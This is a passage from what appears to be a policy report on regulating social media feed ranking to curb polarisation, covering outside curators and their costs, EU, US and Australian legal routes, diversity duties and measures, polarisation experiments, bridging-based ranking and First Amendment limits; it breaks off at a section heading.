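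As Zhou and colleagues finished their paper, an outside developer's personalised "For You" feed became the most-liked custom feed on the network. This supports Fukuyama's hope for competition by showing that an outsider can build a popular ranking. But it also suggests that many people who choose a curator want another personalised feed. A law that opens up ranking could therefore increase competition and still leave users with much the same kind of feed.

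Competition from Bluesky seems to have affected a larger company. Hogg and colleagues report that as Bluesky grew in late 2024, Threads announced that it would let users create feeds.

### What curation would cost

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs a programme on platform regulation at Stanford, supports middleware in her contribution to *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). But she lists four problems to solve first: whether outsiders can process so much data, who will pay them, what curation costs, and what happens to the private posts of a user's friends.

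Outside curators may have to process a lot of data. If a curator has 1 million subscribers who each open the feed 5 times a day, and its software considers 200 candidate posts each time, the software has to evaluate 1 billion candidates a day, counting repeats.

1,000,000 × 5 × 200 = 1 billion scorings a day

That is about 11,600 a second. Suppose also that a language model rereads the post each time to judge whether it is hostile, that the post and instructions together take 300 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that the model costs $0.10 per million tokens. The bill would be $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year.

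Most of this work is unnecessary, because subscribers see many of the same posts. If the billion candidates come from 5 million distinct posts, the model can evaluate each post once and store the result. The cost falls by a factor of 200, to $150 a day or about $55,000 a year. When a subscriber opens the feed, the software only has to look up 200 stored results and combine them with that person's settings, which takes very little computing.

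A curator can store and reuse its judgment of a post only when that judgment is the same for every reader. Whether a post insults the other party is the same for everyone, but the chance of a reply varies by user. A curator that judges posts by their content can therefore need little computation, while one that predicts each user's reactions needs behavioural data and a new calculation for every pair of user and post.

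The saving also shrinks on a larger network. Hogg and colleagues estimate that X carries perhaps 500 million posts a day. Reading each post once would cost $15,000 a day under the same assumptions, still half the cost of the wasteful method, so a curator there would first have to discard most posts with simple rules, such as the reader's language. It would also need indexes to find suitable posts in a fraction of a second, which Hogg and colleagues think is beyond a small start-up. Bluesky's protocol avoids much of the problem by letting a few specialised services do the indexing for many small feeds.

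#### What cheap language models change

Keller worried about curation costs at a time when understanding posts took many people. Facebook employed tens of thousands of moderators working in dozens of languages, which no small curator could match. She suggested a shared database so that when a risqué Brazilian song went viral, curators would not each have to pay to translate the lyrics, but nobody had built one. A language model can now translate the song and explain much of its slang for a fraction of a cent.

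In 2021 Fukuyama wrote that nobody knew whether small firms could use AI to filter so much material. Academic teams led by Piccardi and by Stray have since partly answered that question by using language models to classify posts in thousands of people's feeds. They worked only with posts the platforms had already selected, so they did not have to search a whole network.

Language models help less with two other problems Keller raised. New slang and events keep appearing, and a model may misclassify posts that involve anything newer than its training. She also feared that a shared database would spread the big platforms' judgments to every curator. Shared models could have a similar effect. If a hundred curators use the same model to identify hostile posts, their feeds may differ much less than users expect.

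#### Who pays

Scoring posts is now a small part of the cost. Five engineers at $150,000 each would add $750,000 a year to the $55,000 in the example. With 1 million subscribers, the total would be about 80 cents per person a year. But with 50,000 subscribers, roughly the number of likes for Bluesky's largest feed, the engineers alone would cost $15 per person.

In the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association hoped that churches, charities and others would publish lists of websites to block or allow. According to Keller, these outside curators never appeared because the work was hard, thankless and unpaid. Bluesky has attracted curators, but they are mostly unpaid. One of its largest news feeds carries advertisements in about 2% of its posts and earned its creator an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds told Zhou and colleagues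 that donations no longer cover server costs.

Fukuyama's group thought the law would have to make platforms share some of their advertising revenue with curators. This would bring curators substantial income, but if they earned more when people scrolled for longer, they would have a reason to return to engagement-based ranking. Subscriptions weaken that incentive but limit curation to people willing to pay. Newspapers, universities or unions could also run feeds as part of their existing work. They would not need to make a profit from the feeds, but they would still need engineers.

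#### Friends' private posts

A user can let a curator read their own data, but their friends have not agreed to share theirs. Fukuyama argues that curators should never see what friends share privately. Keller replies that this protects friends but makes the service much worse. In the data she cites, the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 posted publicly. A curator limited to public posts might therefore miss posts from more than 80% of a user's friends, while Facebook could still rank everyone's. The problem is much smaller on X and Bluesky, where most posts are public.

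If curators had to ask each friend for consent, people would get a stream of requests from companies they have never heard of. Hogg and colleagues propose that curators upload their programs to the platform instead of receiving the data. The platform would run each program in a sealed area of its own servers, so no outsider would see any posts. It would then have to operate something like a cloud-computing business, and Hogg and colleagues doubt that any platform would do so unless it were paid or legally required to. Users would also have to trust the platform to run a rival's program faithfully, so a regulator would need to test whether it does.

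Another option is to run the curator's program on the user's own phone, which already receives friends' posts to display them. This would keep private posts from the curator, provided that the program cannot send them off the phone. But the program could only re-rank posts the platform has delivered, and a phone has less computing power than a server.

All these arrangements fail if the platform withdraws access. Block Together, a tool for sharing lists of blocked accounts, could not continue after Twitter stopped letting users export their lists. Block Party lost its access when X began charging heavily for its API. Facebook sued Power Ventures, which showed feeds from several networks in one place, under hacking laws and put it out of business. The best practical argument for a legal right of access is that curators have little reason to invest when they depend on a company's goodwill.

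### Would people choose more partisan curators?

Several of Fukuyama's critics argued that middleware would not reduce the number of toxic posts and might increase it. Users could subscribe to a feed from their own party, or to one that promotes a conspiracy theory. Fukuyama accepts that middleware might deepen polarisation for some people, and First Principles Policy, which wants Australia to require an open market in ranking, lists a "strident politically-aligned lobby group" among the curators users could choose.

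Nobody appears to have offered outside curators to a random group of users and measured their attitudes afterwards, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it supports the critics. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in *Nature* that found people using Google Search engaged with more partisan news than their search results showed them. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the tweets that participants most wanted to see included fewer from the other political side. When Facebook showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, they reacted more often to the ones they still saw.

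Other evidence suggests that a curator who only picked posts from one side would have less effect than critics fear, because users often follow partisan sources already. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) compared ranked and chronological feeds during the 2022 American midterm elections. Ranking moved the average author in the feed to the right by 0.12 points on the study's scale. The difference between accounts with right-leaning and left-leaning networks was 1.54 points, about thirteen times as large.

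The evidence from Bluesky is only weakly reassuring. Of the 24 creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed, only one described a feed on a political topic, and it had fewer than 100 likes. The researchers did not pick their interviewees at random, and many people joined Bluesky after leaving X, so users of Facebook or YouTube might choose differently.

A partisan curator's tone probably matters more than which side it takes. Cutting like-minded posts did not change attitudes in the Facebook trial, but adding hostile posts on X made people colder towards the opposing party. A feed of one party's policy announcements might therefore do little harm, while a feed of the worst things the other party's supporters have said could increase affective polarisation, even among people who already followed only their own side.

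Masnick expects extremists to become isolated, which would make it harder for them to recruit. He notes that alternative networks for people expelled from Facebook and Twitter have not grown much. That is some evidence about fringe groups, but affective polarisation is a problem among ordinary voters, and a feed from a major party or popular broadcaster could reach millions of people.

Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring whether each curator connects or divides people. A certifying body could then warn users about curators that score badly, reward better ones and, in extreme cases, exclude a curator. Hogg and colleagues recognise that choosing this body would be difficult. A body that could exclude a feed for being divisive would hold much of the power over political speech that Fukuyama wants nobody to have. Publishing the scores and letting users choose would avoid this, although people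 who want a partisan feed may well ignore the scores.

### Legal routes

#### Europe

The digital-rights group Panoptykon campaigned in 2021 for an amendment to the Digital Services Act that would have made very large platforms accept outside recommender systems. The final Act does not require this. Article 38 requires only that these platforms offer a feed of their own that does not use profiling.

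Szymielewicz, who writes for the group, now wants the European Commission to read Article 27 more broadly, so that it promotes a choice of outside curators. The text offers little support for this reading, because Article 27(3) applies only where a platform already has several ranking options and does not require it to add more or admit competitors. She acknowledges that courts may interpret the Act conservatively.

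Her other suggestion under the same Act is more plausible. The Commission could issue guidance under Article 35 that recommends offering outside curators as one way to reduce systemic risks. Platforms could still choose other measures, so the guidance would not guarantee outside curation. They may have another reason to offer it. According to Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, a Frankfurt court suggested in a September 2026 judgment that networks that leave the selection of posts to their users could keep legal protection as hosts.

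New legislation would be a firmer basis. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, already requires the dominant messaging services to connect with rivals that ask. It also requires the Commission to consider extending this duty to social networks. That extension would only let networks connect with each other, so Panoptykon asked for more, including a right to replace a platform's ranking with an independent service. Szymielewicz also sees an opportunity in the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law that could let people use any app they like to reach a platform. She describes the revision of the Digital Services Act planned for 2027 as another chance to strengthen Article 27.

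#### The United States and Australia

The closest American proposal is the ACCESS Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2019. It would have made large platforms connect with competitors and let users appoint a registered outside agent to manage their content, interactions and account settings. Such an agent could, in principle, curate a feed. The 2021 House version kept the duties on moving data and connecting networks but left out the right to appoint an agent. None of the versions introduced between 2019 and 2022 became law.

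Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 with a start date of July 2026, requires social media companies to let users share their data, including their list of connections, with other services through open interfaces. This makes it easier to leave a network or build a rival app, but it does not require the original network to show a feed ranked by someone else. The law mainly promotes interoperability between networks, so it would help a new network like Bluesky more than it would help someone who wants to stay on Instagram with a different curator.

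Diab (2024), in *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms*, argues that laws such as the Filter Bubble bill don't go far enough, because a feed that doesn't use personal data can still promote inflammatory posts. He would require platforms to offer either much finer control over ranking or a choice of outside algorithms. Platforms could still offer their own feeds to users who want them.

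In Australia, First Principles Policy proposed in September 2026 that large platforms should meet their duty of care by separating ranking from the hosting of posts and from users' lists of connections. The government's draft that month did not require this. The draft's "user empowerment tools" would let users manage how a service's features work, and a minister might argue that these tools include the choice of an outside curator. A company would probably reply that letting users manage its own features does not oblige it to admit a competitor's.

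#### What a mandate would need to say

A first mandate could cover only the re-ranking of public posts, which would avoid sharing friends' private data and most of the cost of indexing a network. The platform would send the chosen curator a batch of candidate posts, and the app would show them in the order the curator returned. The batch would have to be large and varied, because a curator cannot promote a post that the platform has left out. A batch of 1,000 posts would give the curator a real choice, but if the platform sent only the 20 it was already going to show, the curator could do little more than reorder them.

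The rule would also need to make the app remember the user's choice, as the Dutch court required of Meta for feeds without profiling, and to cap what the platform may charge curators for access. It should let the platform cut off a curator that steals data or spreads malware, but only if the platform publishes its reasons and the curator can appeal quickly to the regulator. Otherwise a platform could use security as a pretext to remove a successful competitor.

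## Favouring diverse or long-form content

Chronological feeds and outside curators affect only the people who choose them. Diversity rules apply to the default feed, so they reach everyone who uses it, but someone has to decide which posts count as diverse. Public debate often confuses four separate duties: showing a minimum amount of opposing viewpoints, giving prominence to trusted news, not discriminating between viewpoints, and favouring long-form content. Experiments that showed people more opposing viewpoints have had conflicting results, and there is hardly any evidence that longer content polarises people less.

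### Four separate duties

| Duty | What the platform must do | Model or proposal | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for opposing viewpoints | Show each user a minimum share of posts from the other side | US Fairness Doctrine, for broadcasters | The politics of each post and each user |
| Prominence | Make approved sources easy to find | EU rules for television, German plans for feeds, Canada's discoverability rules | Which sources qualify |
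| Non-discrimination | Rank different publishers or viewpoints by the same criteria | Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, a Texas law of 2021 | Whether a difference in treatment has a good reason |
| Long-form preference | Rank longer or deeper material above short posts and clips | No established legal model | What counts as long or deep |

The US Federal Communications Commission applied the Fairness Doctrine to broadcasters from 1949 to 1987. It required them to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. A station could do this across its whole schedule and choose the speakers itself. A social network has no common schedule, so a similar rule would have to set a share for each user's feed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein once suggested that partisan websites might have to link to opposing ones, but later preferred voluntary measures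 such as a button for opposing viewpoints.

Prominence rules began with television. Since 2018 EU law has let member states give "appropriate prominence" to audiovisual services of general interest. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among its 16 federal states, requires smart television menus to make services that regulators have recognised as having "public value" easy to find.

The German states now want to extend this to feeds. The Rundfunkkommission's *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025), a discussion paper from the states' joint broadcasting commission, preferred placing individual items in feeds and search results to sending users to a separate section for reliable content. Publishers could label their posts as news, sport, background or children's content so that the ranking system could favour them. According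 to Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen*, a report of 12 November 2026, the states plan for users to regularly see public-value journalism in their personal feeds on services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

The technology industry association Bitkom (2026) called an update of the treaty overdue, but another trade group, BVDW, objects to national rules for platforms. Its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten des Digitalen Medienstaatsvertrags* (2026) argues that such rules usually conflict with the EU's country-of-origin principle, under which an online service follows the law of the member state where it is based, which for Meta and TikTok is Ireland. The states disagree, writing in their paper that rules on findability must also cover services based abroad.

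Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator require streaming services to make Canadian programmes easier to discover, but does not let it prescribe a particular algorithm. Rules for social networks could likewise require a result and leave the method to the company. Favouring domestic content would do little to reduce polarisation, however, because a programme's nationality does not indicate its politics.

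The German treaty already contains a non-discrimination rule for social networks and search engines. Section 94 (Gesetze Bayern, *MStV*) covers journalistic services whose visibility a platform strongly influences. A platform discriminates if, without an objective reason, it systematically departs from its published ranking criteria in favour of or against a particular service. It also discriminates if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly obstruct such services.

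A platform that announces it ranks posts by age and predicted interest would breach section 94 if it secretly halved one newspaper's score without a good reason. But a platform that applies its criteria evenly can comply and still show a user only one side of politics. The section protects publishers, and except in obvious cases, only the affected publisher can complain.

The rule also works only if platforms publish usable criteria. IRIS, the legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that in December 2025 a higher court in Schleswig-Holstein upheld an order provisionally requiring Facebook to explain its criteria better. A Berlin court has asked the EU's top court whether Germany can impose such duties on companies based elsewhere in the EU, according to MLex (2025).

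The Texas law, HB 20, protects ordinary users as well as publishers. It forbids the largest platforms to "censor" people because of their viewpoint, and its definition of censoring includes reducing a post's visibility. This could make it harder to reduce polarisation. If a platform demoted posts expressing contempt for either party, a user could argue that contempt is a viewpoint, even though the platform treated both parties alike.

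### Measuring exposure diversity

Exposure diversity is the variety of sources or viewpoints a user actually sees, as distinct from those available. A network can carry every newspaper in a country but show a particular user only one. Pal's *The algorithm's grip* describes how media policy has moved from counting available sources towards measuring what people consume, because attention is now scarcer than outlets.

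Entropy, a measure from information theory, offers a simple way to put a number on it:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the feed in one category. Entropy is zero when every post falls in the same category and highest when the categories have equal shares. With three categories the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. For an invented feed of ten posts, of which eight are like-minded, one is neutral and one is opposing:

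H = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.26 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.92 bits

| Feed | Like-minded | Neutral | Opposing | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| After a floor of three opposing posts | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.49 |
| After a floor of three neutral news posts | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Original feed, labelled differently | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.36 |
| Mostly opposing posts | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.92 |

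The floor for neutral news raises entropy about two-thirds as much as the floor for opposing views, without adding any opposing posts. The last feed has the same entropy as the original one, although a user would find it very different. Entropy also ignores tone, so it counts a calm argument for a tax rise the same as an insult to people who oppose the rise.

#### Who labels the posts

The fourth row of the table has the same posts as the original feed, but a different person labelled them. Suppose three of the eight like-minded posts are a newspaper's reports on a strike. Someone who labels posts by the paper's audience, which leans the same way as the user, would call them like-minded, while someone who reads the reports would call them neutral. If the law required at least 1.3 bits, the feed would pass only under the second method.

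A company that labels the posts on its own network could comply with a diversity rule by widening its definition of "neutral". If the regulator does the labelling, a public body is classifying political speech. An outside panel avoids both problems but can't read millions of posts a day, so it would have to train or check a classifier. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, describe placing opinions relative to one another as "extremely complex, even for humans". As a stopgap, they suggest using the parties of the politicians mentioned in an article. This works poorly for coverage of a strike, where the main voices may belong to no party.

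Which posts count as "like-minded" or "opposing" also depends on the user, so a floor requires profiling. Giving every user the same mix of left-wing and right-wing posts would avoid profiling, but it would increase exposure to the other side only for people whose feeds were already lopsided.

#### Position and the choice of target

A simple count also doesn't account for position. Suppose a post's share of attention is proportional to 1/rank, so that the second post gets half as much as the first. The three opposing posts in the 5–2–3 feed then get 11% of the attention if they come last and 63% if they come first. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that most of the measures they propose leave out order. *RADio*, a later framework, adds it, according to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025).

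A harder problem is choosing the mix to aim for. Vrijenhoek and colleagues show that the answer depends on one's theory of democracy. They measure the distance between a feed and its target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = sum over opinions of target share × log₂(target share / share in the feed)

Suppose 60% of published opinions support a new motorway, 30% oppose it and 10% want a railway instead, and a user sees ten posts split 6, 3 and 1.

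| Theory of democracy | What the feed should do | Target | Distance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory | Reflect the opinions in society | 60, 30, 10 | 0 |
| Deliberative | Give every opinion equal space | 33, 33, 33 | 0.35 |
| Critical | Amplify voices that people rarely hear | 10, 30, 60 | 1.29 |

The same feed can be perfect by one standard of diversity and poor by another. The liberal theory of democracy sets no diversity target because it trusts people to choose what they read. Vrijenhoek and colleagues want media companies to choose between this theory and three others according to their own mission. A statutory quota would make that choice for every network, perhaps without legislators realising it.

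### Does seeing the other side reduce hostility?

The best-known evidence against favouring diverse content comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In late 2017 they surveyed 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and opinion leaders on the other political side.

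Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views (0.11 standard deviations, p = 0.008). Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, a shift that could easily be due to chance. The Republican shift was about as large as the one Gauthier and colleagues later found when they switched X's ranking on.

Reports of this experiment often quote a much larger effect of 0.60 points, for Republicans who correctly answered every question about the account's posts. Most of the increase comes from the method, which assumes that the offer affected only people who complied with it and so divides the overall effect by their share of the group. Of the 316 Republicans who got the offer, 121 answered some but not all of the questions, and 0.12 divided by 121/316 gives 0.31, the published figure for them. The larger numbers are therefore not separate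 evidence that more exposure causes a bigger backlash. The 0.60 figure is also based on only 53 people.

Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift, and they did not claim that opposing views polarise people in every setting. The shift may have come from seeing more politics of any kind, or from hearing mainly from prominent figures, who are more polarised than ordinary voters.

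*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a larger experiment on Facebook with the opposite implication. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American adults and offered random groups the chance to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets or four conservative ones. About half of those offered subscribed to at least one. Everything else on Facebook worked as usual. A follow-up survey about two months later drew 17,635 responses.

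The political leaning of the outlets had no measurable effect on people's opinions about policy, but it affected their feelings about the parties. According to slides by Levy (2024), the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party was 0.58 degrees smaller among those offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones. For people who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.96 degrees.

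Levy compared the two treated groups with each other because people in them were less likely than the control group to answer the final survey. The comparison therefore can't show whether opposing news reduced hostility, like-minded news increased it, or both. For a drafter, the first effect would support adding opposing posts, while the second would support removing agreeable ones. In the Facebook trial, showing people less from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarisation.

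Levy also estimated the possible effect of a balanced feed. Opposing outlets supplied about 17% of the relevant news posts in the control group's feeds, and each extra percentage point narrowed the party gap by about 0.12 degrees. Raising the share to 50% would therefore narrow the gap by 3.94 degrees. This is the best available estimate of a quota's effect, but it depends on each extra point having the same effect, and on people reacting to posts the law puts in their feeds as they do to posts from outlets they chose to follow.

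The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Bail and colleagues measured policy views, while Levy found a fall in hostility towards the opposing party, and people can like their opponents better without agreeing with them. Levy also offered people established news outlets, whereas the accounts Bail and colleagues used included politicians and campaigners. According to an American Economic Association summary, *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021), Levy's own explanation is that people came to understand the other side's arguments better. A month of retweets from politicians and campaigners may not improve that understanding.

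A later experiment by Stray and colleagues fits this reading. It slightly reduced polarisation by adding news from reliable outlets with varied politics. They also cite a meta-analysis in which attempts to reduce hostility between parties narrowed the gap by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of these attempts were one-off treatments, and the reviewers doubted the effects would last.

A modelling study, *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), shows why the average result may mislead. In its simulations, varied exposure brings a divided population together if people move towards the opinions they see, but divides it further if they move away from them. The model uses no data on real users, and researchers dispute how often people move away. Still, a legislator who orders a quota is assuming that people will move towards the opinions they see,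 and the experiments suggest that their reaction depends partly on the source and tone of the posts.

Levy also found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both. This suggests a more modest rule that would require platforms to show posts from followed accounts at the same rate whatever their politics, without adding anything users had not asked for.

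### Ranking by agreement across sides

Advocates of bridging-based ranking, including the researchers Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, offer it as an alternative to quotas because it promotes posts that users on both sides of a divide approve of. No official has to define balance, and a post that one side shares only to mock the other gains no advantage in the ranking.

Suppose 60% of left-wing users and 2% of right-wing users approve of a post attacking a politician, while 30% and 28% approve of a report on a hospital closure. Averaging the two approval rates puts the attack ahead, at 31% against 29%. Multiplying them gives the attack a score of 0.012 and the report 0.084, which is seven times as high.

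X already uses a more elaborate version to decide which user-written fact-checks, called Community Notes, to display under posts. The system models each rating of a note like this:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The final term accounts for approval that comes from political agreement. If only left-wing raters like a note, the model attributes their ratings to viewpoint and the note's quality score stays low. The score rises when people who usually disagree find the note helpful, and X displays notes whose scores pass a set threshold. The model learns each person's viewpoint from past ratings, so nobody has to label users or notes as left-wing or right-wing.

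Ranking a whole feed this way is harder. Non-political posts, such as photographs of puppies, also appeal to people on both sides, so a platform would have to apply the score only to political posts, and someone would have to decide which posts are political. A single left–right scale suits the United States better than a country with six parties in parliament. Organised groups could also pose as members of the other side. The most serious objection, from the critical theory of democracy, is that a minority with a justified grievance may win little approval from the majority, and this ranking would keep its posts low in the feed.

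The evidence for this approach is encouraging but limited. Stray and colleagues cite leaked platform experiments as one reason to expect benefits, but in their own trial the ranking closest to this approach had no significant effect on polarisation by itself. That ranking used a language model's predictions, so one based on real reactions might do better or worse.

### Long-form content

The case for long-form content is that complicated issues need space and short posts reward slogans. A duty to favour it has less support in law or research than the other duties. The deliberative recommender described by Vrijenhoek and colleagues, which favours background information, commentary and discussion, comes close to this, as does the German proposal for a "background" label, but neither uses length as the criterion.

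A rule favouring diverse or long-form content would first have to specify what to measure. Length is easy to check but reveals little about quality. Watch time is a form of engagement, which is part of what critics want platforms to stop rewarding. Depth is closest to what such a rule is meant to promote, but it is the hardest of the three to measure.

Length, watch time and share watched can rank the same videos differently. If the average viewer watches 6 minutes of a 60-minute interview and all of a one-minute clip, the interview ranks higher on length and watch time, but the clip ranks higher on share watched, at 100% against 10%. None of these measures shows whether a video is informative.

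After YouTube began to reward watch time in 2012, many creators padded their videos past ten minutes, the length above which they could insert extra advertisements. YouTube cut that limit to eight minutes in 2020. If the law favoured videos over ten minutes, a partisan channel could qualify by joining 30-second insults into one compilation. Written posts are even easier to pad, since a language model can turn a 40-word insult into a 1,000-word essay at almost no cost.

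There is very little evidence that format affects polarisation. None of the large feed experiments compared long and short versions of the same material. When Stray and colleagues added news, they changed the source and subject of the posts as well as the style, so their result can't be attributed to length. Long-form content can also be fiercely partisan, as three-hour American talk-radio shows are.

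Researchers could test the effect of length fairly simply by showing one group full ten-minute arguments and another group 40-second clips of the same arguments by the same speakers, then asking both groups to rate the parties. The clips would have to keep the speaker's tone, because picking the angriest 40 seconds would change tone as well as length. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group. Until someone runs such a test, a legal preference for long-form content would rest on intuition.

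Lawmakers can help long-form work without requiring platforms to rank it higher. Newspaper articles usually appear in a feed as links, and a platform that wants to keep people in its app has a reason to demote them. The Rundfunkkommission paper suggests forbidding platforms to rank posts lower for containing outside links or to make articles harder to find because they are behind a paywall. These rules would help a free tabloid story as much as a paywalled essay, so no one would have to judge an article's depth. Platforms could also let users filter their feeds by length.

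### Who decides what counts as balanced?

The main objection to all these duties except plain non-discrimination is that the state, or a body it appoints, would decide which views deserve an audience. The history of the Fairness Doctrine partly supports this worry. During the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, Democratic operatives organised complaints under the doctrine against right-wing radio stations. In 1985 the Federal Communications Commission itself concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues, because avoiding them was safer than risking a dispute over balance. A social network under a viewpoint quota could likewise show less political content.

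Hungary shows how a regulator can use ordinary licensing powers against a critical broadcaster. Klubrádió, a commercial station critical of Viktor Orbán's government, had broadcast since 1999 and lost its Budapest frequency in 2021. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by keeping the station off the air (*Vertragsverletzung eines Mitgliedstaats*, 2026). Although the case concerned radio, a five-year wait for a judgment would also be too long for a publisher that lost its prominence in feeds before an election.

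Supporters of diversity duties reply that companies already decide which speech gets an audience when they set the weights in a ranking formula, and that voters cannot remove those companies' managers. Bavaria's chief media regulator, Thorsten Schmiege, makes a related point in *BLM-Präsident Dr. Thorsten Schmiege* (2026), asking what use the best reporting is if feeds filter it out or outrage crowds it out. The supporters' argument shows that leaving platforms alone isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that a government would choose better. A government also has a more direct interest in what voters read about it.

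A second reply is that the law can give the decision to a body independent of ministers, as Germany does with its states' media regulators. The Rundfunkkommission paper proposes an exhaustive list of criteria for public-value status, possibly with numerical thresholds. For broader privileges, it suggests presuming that publishers qualify if they declare their independence from states and parties, follow recognised journalistic standards and have people check any AI-generated content. These tests concern how a newsroom works rather than its opinions. But the paper would also suspend privileges after serious breaches of journalistic standards, and a regulator under political pressure could find such breaches mainly among the government's critics. Established publishers also gain from criteria that small newcomers can't afford to meet.

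The risk of capture grows with the judgment a duty requires. A simple test can show whether a platform demotes links, but checking whether it departed from its own criteria requires access to its records. A list of approved news sources depends on who sits on the committee, and a quota for opposing views would require political labels for almost every post. A cautious legislature could start with the rules on links and equal treatment, and require the largest platforms to publish the exposure diversity of their feeds under at least two independent labelling methods. If the methods disagreed as widely as in the strike example, legislators would know before writing a quota that they had no reliable way to enforce it.

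## Keeping the rule within free speech and liability law

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to feed rules is the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court regards much of a platform's ranking as the platform's own speech. In the European Union, platforms already have legal duties on disclosure and feed choice. Since June 2026, they may also lose their protection against lawsuits over users' posts if their algorithms decide what people see.

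### Curation as speech in the United States

The question reached the US Supreme Court after NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged two state laws from 2021. One was HB 20, the Texas ban on viewpoint discrimination, and the other was a Florida law that restricted how platforms could treat political candidates and news publishers.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court sent the cases back without deciding whether either law was valid. NetChoice had challenged each law as a whole, which normally succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had looked at the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube but not at direct messages, online marketplaces or other services the laws might cover.

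Five justices still explained how the First Amendment applies to those main feeds. A newspaper editor or parade organiser expresses something by choosing which other people's messages to include, and Justice Elena Kagan's opinion treats Facebook's News Feed the same way. The First Amendment protects the platform's choices even if it excludes only a little. Texas had said it wanted to correct a bias against conservatives, but the Court replied that a government may not change what private speakers say to produce a better balance of opinion. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, called this part of the opinion nonbinding, but appeals courts have relied on it.

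The Court did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", with no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform expresses anything when its algorithm only shows people whatever they seem to like.

Engagement-based ranking is hard to classify as either editorial judgment or a mere response to users' behaviour, because the predictions come from that behaviour but the company chooses the weights. A platform can call a heavy weight on replies an editorial judgment about what makes a good conversation. A state can answer that the weight is the same for a recipe and a racist joke, so it conveys no view about either. The large networks also remove or demote spam, violence and other material under their own rules, so hardly any feed responds *solely* to behaviour. A court could protect the content rules but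 not the behavioural predictions. To benefit from that distinction, a drafter should restrict the use of behavioural data and leave the platform's content rules alone.

### Testing each rule against the First Amendment

American courts apply one of three tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The rule depends on what the speech says, or forces someone to express an opinion | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
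| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The rule makes a business disclose plain facts about what it offers | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |

#### Disclosure

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this, because the disclosure was factual, uncontroversial and about the terms of his own service. In 2018 the Court refused to extend this test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions, a service the clinics did not provide.

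The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Zauderer* to Florida's law in 2022. The court let the state require platforms to publish their standards, but not to send each affected user a thorough explanation of every removal. In *Moody* the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether those explanations unduly burden the platforms' expression.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit set a limit that matters more for polarisation. A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they handled such posts. California defended this as transparency about existing policies, but the court said the reports would make companies describe their policies in the state's terms and so take positions on contested questions.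 It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the provisions probably could not pass. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce them.

Under these decisions, some parts of the model disclosure clause proposed for platforms are safer than others. Requiring a platform to publish the weight of each predicted reaction looks like a *Zauderer* disclosure, since "a reply counts for 5 points" is a fact about how the service works. Requiring it to publish the share of views that go to hostile political posts is much riskier, because someone has to decide which posts are hostile, and under AB 587 the company made that decision. A drafter could instead make the platform release neutral figures, such as how often it showed each public political post in each feed, and leave the classification to outside researchers, so that nobody would attribute the judgment to the platform. A judge could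 still find the duty burdensome if it meant running a permanent experiment, so the figures should come from records the company already keeps.

#### Feed options and limits

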